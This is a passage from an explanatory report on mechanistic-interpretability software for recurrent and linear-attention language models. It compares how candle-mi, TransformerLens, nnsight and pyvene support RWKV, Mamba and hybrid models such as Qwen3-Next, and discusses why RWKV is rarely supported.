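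Two other Python tools, nnsight and pyvene, are more general. The roadmap of candle-mi, last updated in March 2026, describes nnsight as a wrapper that works with any PyTorch model, and pyvene as a library for configuring interventions on any PyTorch model, including recurrent networks. Both can access RWKV's linear layers, and recent versions of nnsight can also access individual operations inside a module's code. These would include a recurrence written as an ordinary loop, but not one inside a compiled kernel. With either tool, the researcher still has to find the right operation in each model's code, derive the effective attention and write the knockout.

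EleutherAI released the code for its steering and lens experiments (Paulo et al.) as "rnngineering". It includes state steering on Mamba and RWKV-5, but it was written for those experiments, so someone starting on RWKV-7 would have to adapt it.

| Tool | Linear RNNs | Ready-made | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| candle-mi | RWKV-6, RWKV-7 | State, decay, effective attention, state knockout, write scaling | Changes to the residual stream; keys, values and receptances |
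| TransformerLens | Mamba, Mamba-2, some hybrids | Hooks around the state update; effective attention for Mamba-2 | A hook on Mamba-2's state; RWKV (as of May 2026) |
| Mamba Lens | Mamba | Hooks inside the block | RWKV |
| nnsight, pyvene | Any in PyTorch | Access to any module | Standard hooks for state, decay and write |

A narrower version of the claim holds up against these tools. Only candle-mi has ready-made hooks for RWKV's state, decay and effective attention.

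### Why most tools leave RWKV out

There is little direct evidence on why developers omit RWKV, so the usual explanations have to be judged by what the tools cover instead.

Popularity alone can't explain which models TransformerLens supports. The library covers some models with few practical users. Its list of adapters from May 2026 includes nanoGPT and minGPT, two small codebases for teaching and experimenting, and it later added OpenAI's original GPT from 2018. These models have attention layers, so existing methods apply to them directly. RWKV has a sizeable following. In July 2026 its main code repository had 13,898 stars and 942 forks, and the front page mentioned a chat server with more than 9,000 members, although stars accumulate over years and the last code change was 11 months old.

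RWKV models are also small. The RWKV-7 checkpoints in candle-mi's roadmap range from 0.1 to 2.9 billion parameters, though RWKV-6 goes up to 14 billion. Interpretability researchers have generally been willing to study small models. The same roadmap calls GPT-2 the "fruit fly" of the field, and several of the Mamba circuit studies used models with fewer than 400 million parameters. But small size limits which behaviours researchers can study, as Jacopin found when the RWKV-6 model he used could not write meaningful code.

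A stronger reason for omitting RWKV is that it went through four designs between 2023 and 2025, and tools written for one version don't work on the next. candle-mi's roadmap lists the differences a developer has to handle, from the shape of the state to whether the model reads it before or after updating it. The names of the weights and configuration settings also change. According to the roadmap, the RWKV team has archived versions 4 to 6, and candle-mi supports only versions 6 and 7.

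Transformers have changed much less in the parts that matter to these tools. The seven transformer families that candle-mi had tested all use the same naming scheme for their weights. One implementation with about a dozen settings covers them, and supporting another family takes about 30 lines of configuration code. Each version of RWKV, by contrast, needs its own recurrence code. This is only about 50 lines, but the developer also has to make the effective attention and the knockout match it, then check everything against a reference model.

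Small implementation mismatches can greatly increase error. Falcon-Mamba normalises three of the quantities that control its state update, while the original Mamba does not. When TransformerLens developers left this step out of their version of the update, the difference from the original model rose from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001, according to the project's code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*.

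Most interpretability methods were developed and tested on transformers, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For Mamba and RWKV, Barez, Wu and colleagues list basic questions that this earlier work did not address, such as how a recurrent state stores information and how to trace a cause from one state update to the next. Mohan and colleagues likewise call the interpretability of state space models "relatively underexplored". The software reflects this history. The adapters Larson describes map every model onto a few shared components: embedding, attention, feed-forward layers, normalisation and blocks. A recurrent layer has no natural place among these.

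Developers attributed the slow addition of new models in general to the work each one required. Larson calls this work the biggest problem in earlier versions of TransformerLens, because each architecture had to fit the shared implementation and any deviation from the original could introduce bugs. A funding request on Manifund for the new wrapping system also cites the work of rewriting and checking each model.

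Wrapping has since made new models much easier to add. AI coding assistants have probably helped too. One set of changes in TransformerLens' repository added about ten architectures, with Claude Fable 5 listed as co-author on each. But wrapping keeps a model's original code, and the state stays hidden inside it. TransformerLens therefore supports Mamba-2 without a hook on its state, while candle-mi has a state hook because its developers rewrote the model.

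The lack of state hooks and the lack of RWKV support probably have different causes. Making adapters easier to write doesn't provide state hooks, because someone still has to rewrite the recurrence and decide which hooks are useful. By September 2026, TransformerLens had begun to do this for Mamba by adding an optional eager version of its state update. RWKV's absence from the May list probably has more to do with low demand and changing formats. The RWKV class in a recent version of Hugging Face's library still defaults to a configuration for RWKV-4, while the published RWKV-7 checkpoints use the format of a separate library, flash-linear-attention. TransformerLens supports other models that come with their own code, so it could support RWKV-7 too, but adding it is harder than adding a model built into Hugging Face's library.

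### Recurrent layers in hybrid models

Recurrent layers have meanwhile spread through hybrid models, which combine them with ordinary attention. Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, covers hybrids alongside the standard forms of attention. Two main types of recurrent layer have spread this way:

| Recurrent layer | Hybrid models |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, IBM's Bamba and Granite hybrids, the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-H1 |
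| Gated DeltaNet or a close variant | Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear |

Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use linear attention in about three quarters of their layers. Alibaba's newer models also use this design. TransformerLens has one adapter for both a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and its Qwen3.6 successor, whose backbone, according to TransformerLens, mixes Gated DeltaNet and full attention.

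None of these models uses RWKV layers, but Gated DeltaNet is a close relative of RWKV-7. It combines DeltaNet's erasure rule with a decay that depends on the input. To compute effective attention for RWKV-7, candle-mi carries the receptance backwards through the text. Because the two architectures are so similar, this method should work for Gated DeltaNet with few changes. Tools built for RWKV-7 could therefore be useful for studying models that many more people use.

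Interpretability software covers the hybrids better than RWKV. TransformerLens' May 2026 list included adapters for Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and a Granite hybrid, but none for Kimi Linear. By September, its repository also recorded work on Bamba, Nemotron-H, Falcon-H1 and the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.5. candle-mi's roadmap lists Mamba only as a possible future extension.

Some of this support is only lightly tested. TransformerLens developers checked the Bamba and Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts adapters on tiny models but had not yet verified the full-size versions. In the Bamba test, a tiny model with random weights could generate a different final token with its cache than without it, because Hugging Face's code gave slightly different numbers in the two modes. A researcher comparing a normal run with an intervention on such a model can avoid this discrepancy by using the same mode for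 both.

Hybrids also make experiments designed for attention harder to interpret. If a researcher blocks attention to one token in every full-attention layer of Qwen3-Next, the linear-attention layers can still carry that token's information forward in their states. If the model's answer doesn't change, the token may be unimportant, or the linear-attention layers may have supplied its information. Distinguishing the two requires a knockout in those layers as well. candle-mi has one for RWKV-6 and RWKV-7, but it doesn't support these hybrids.
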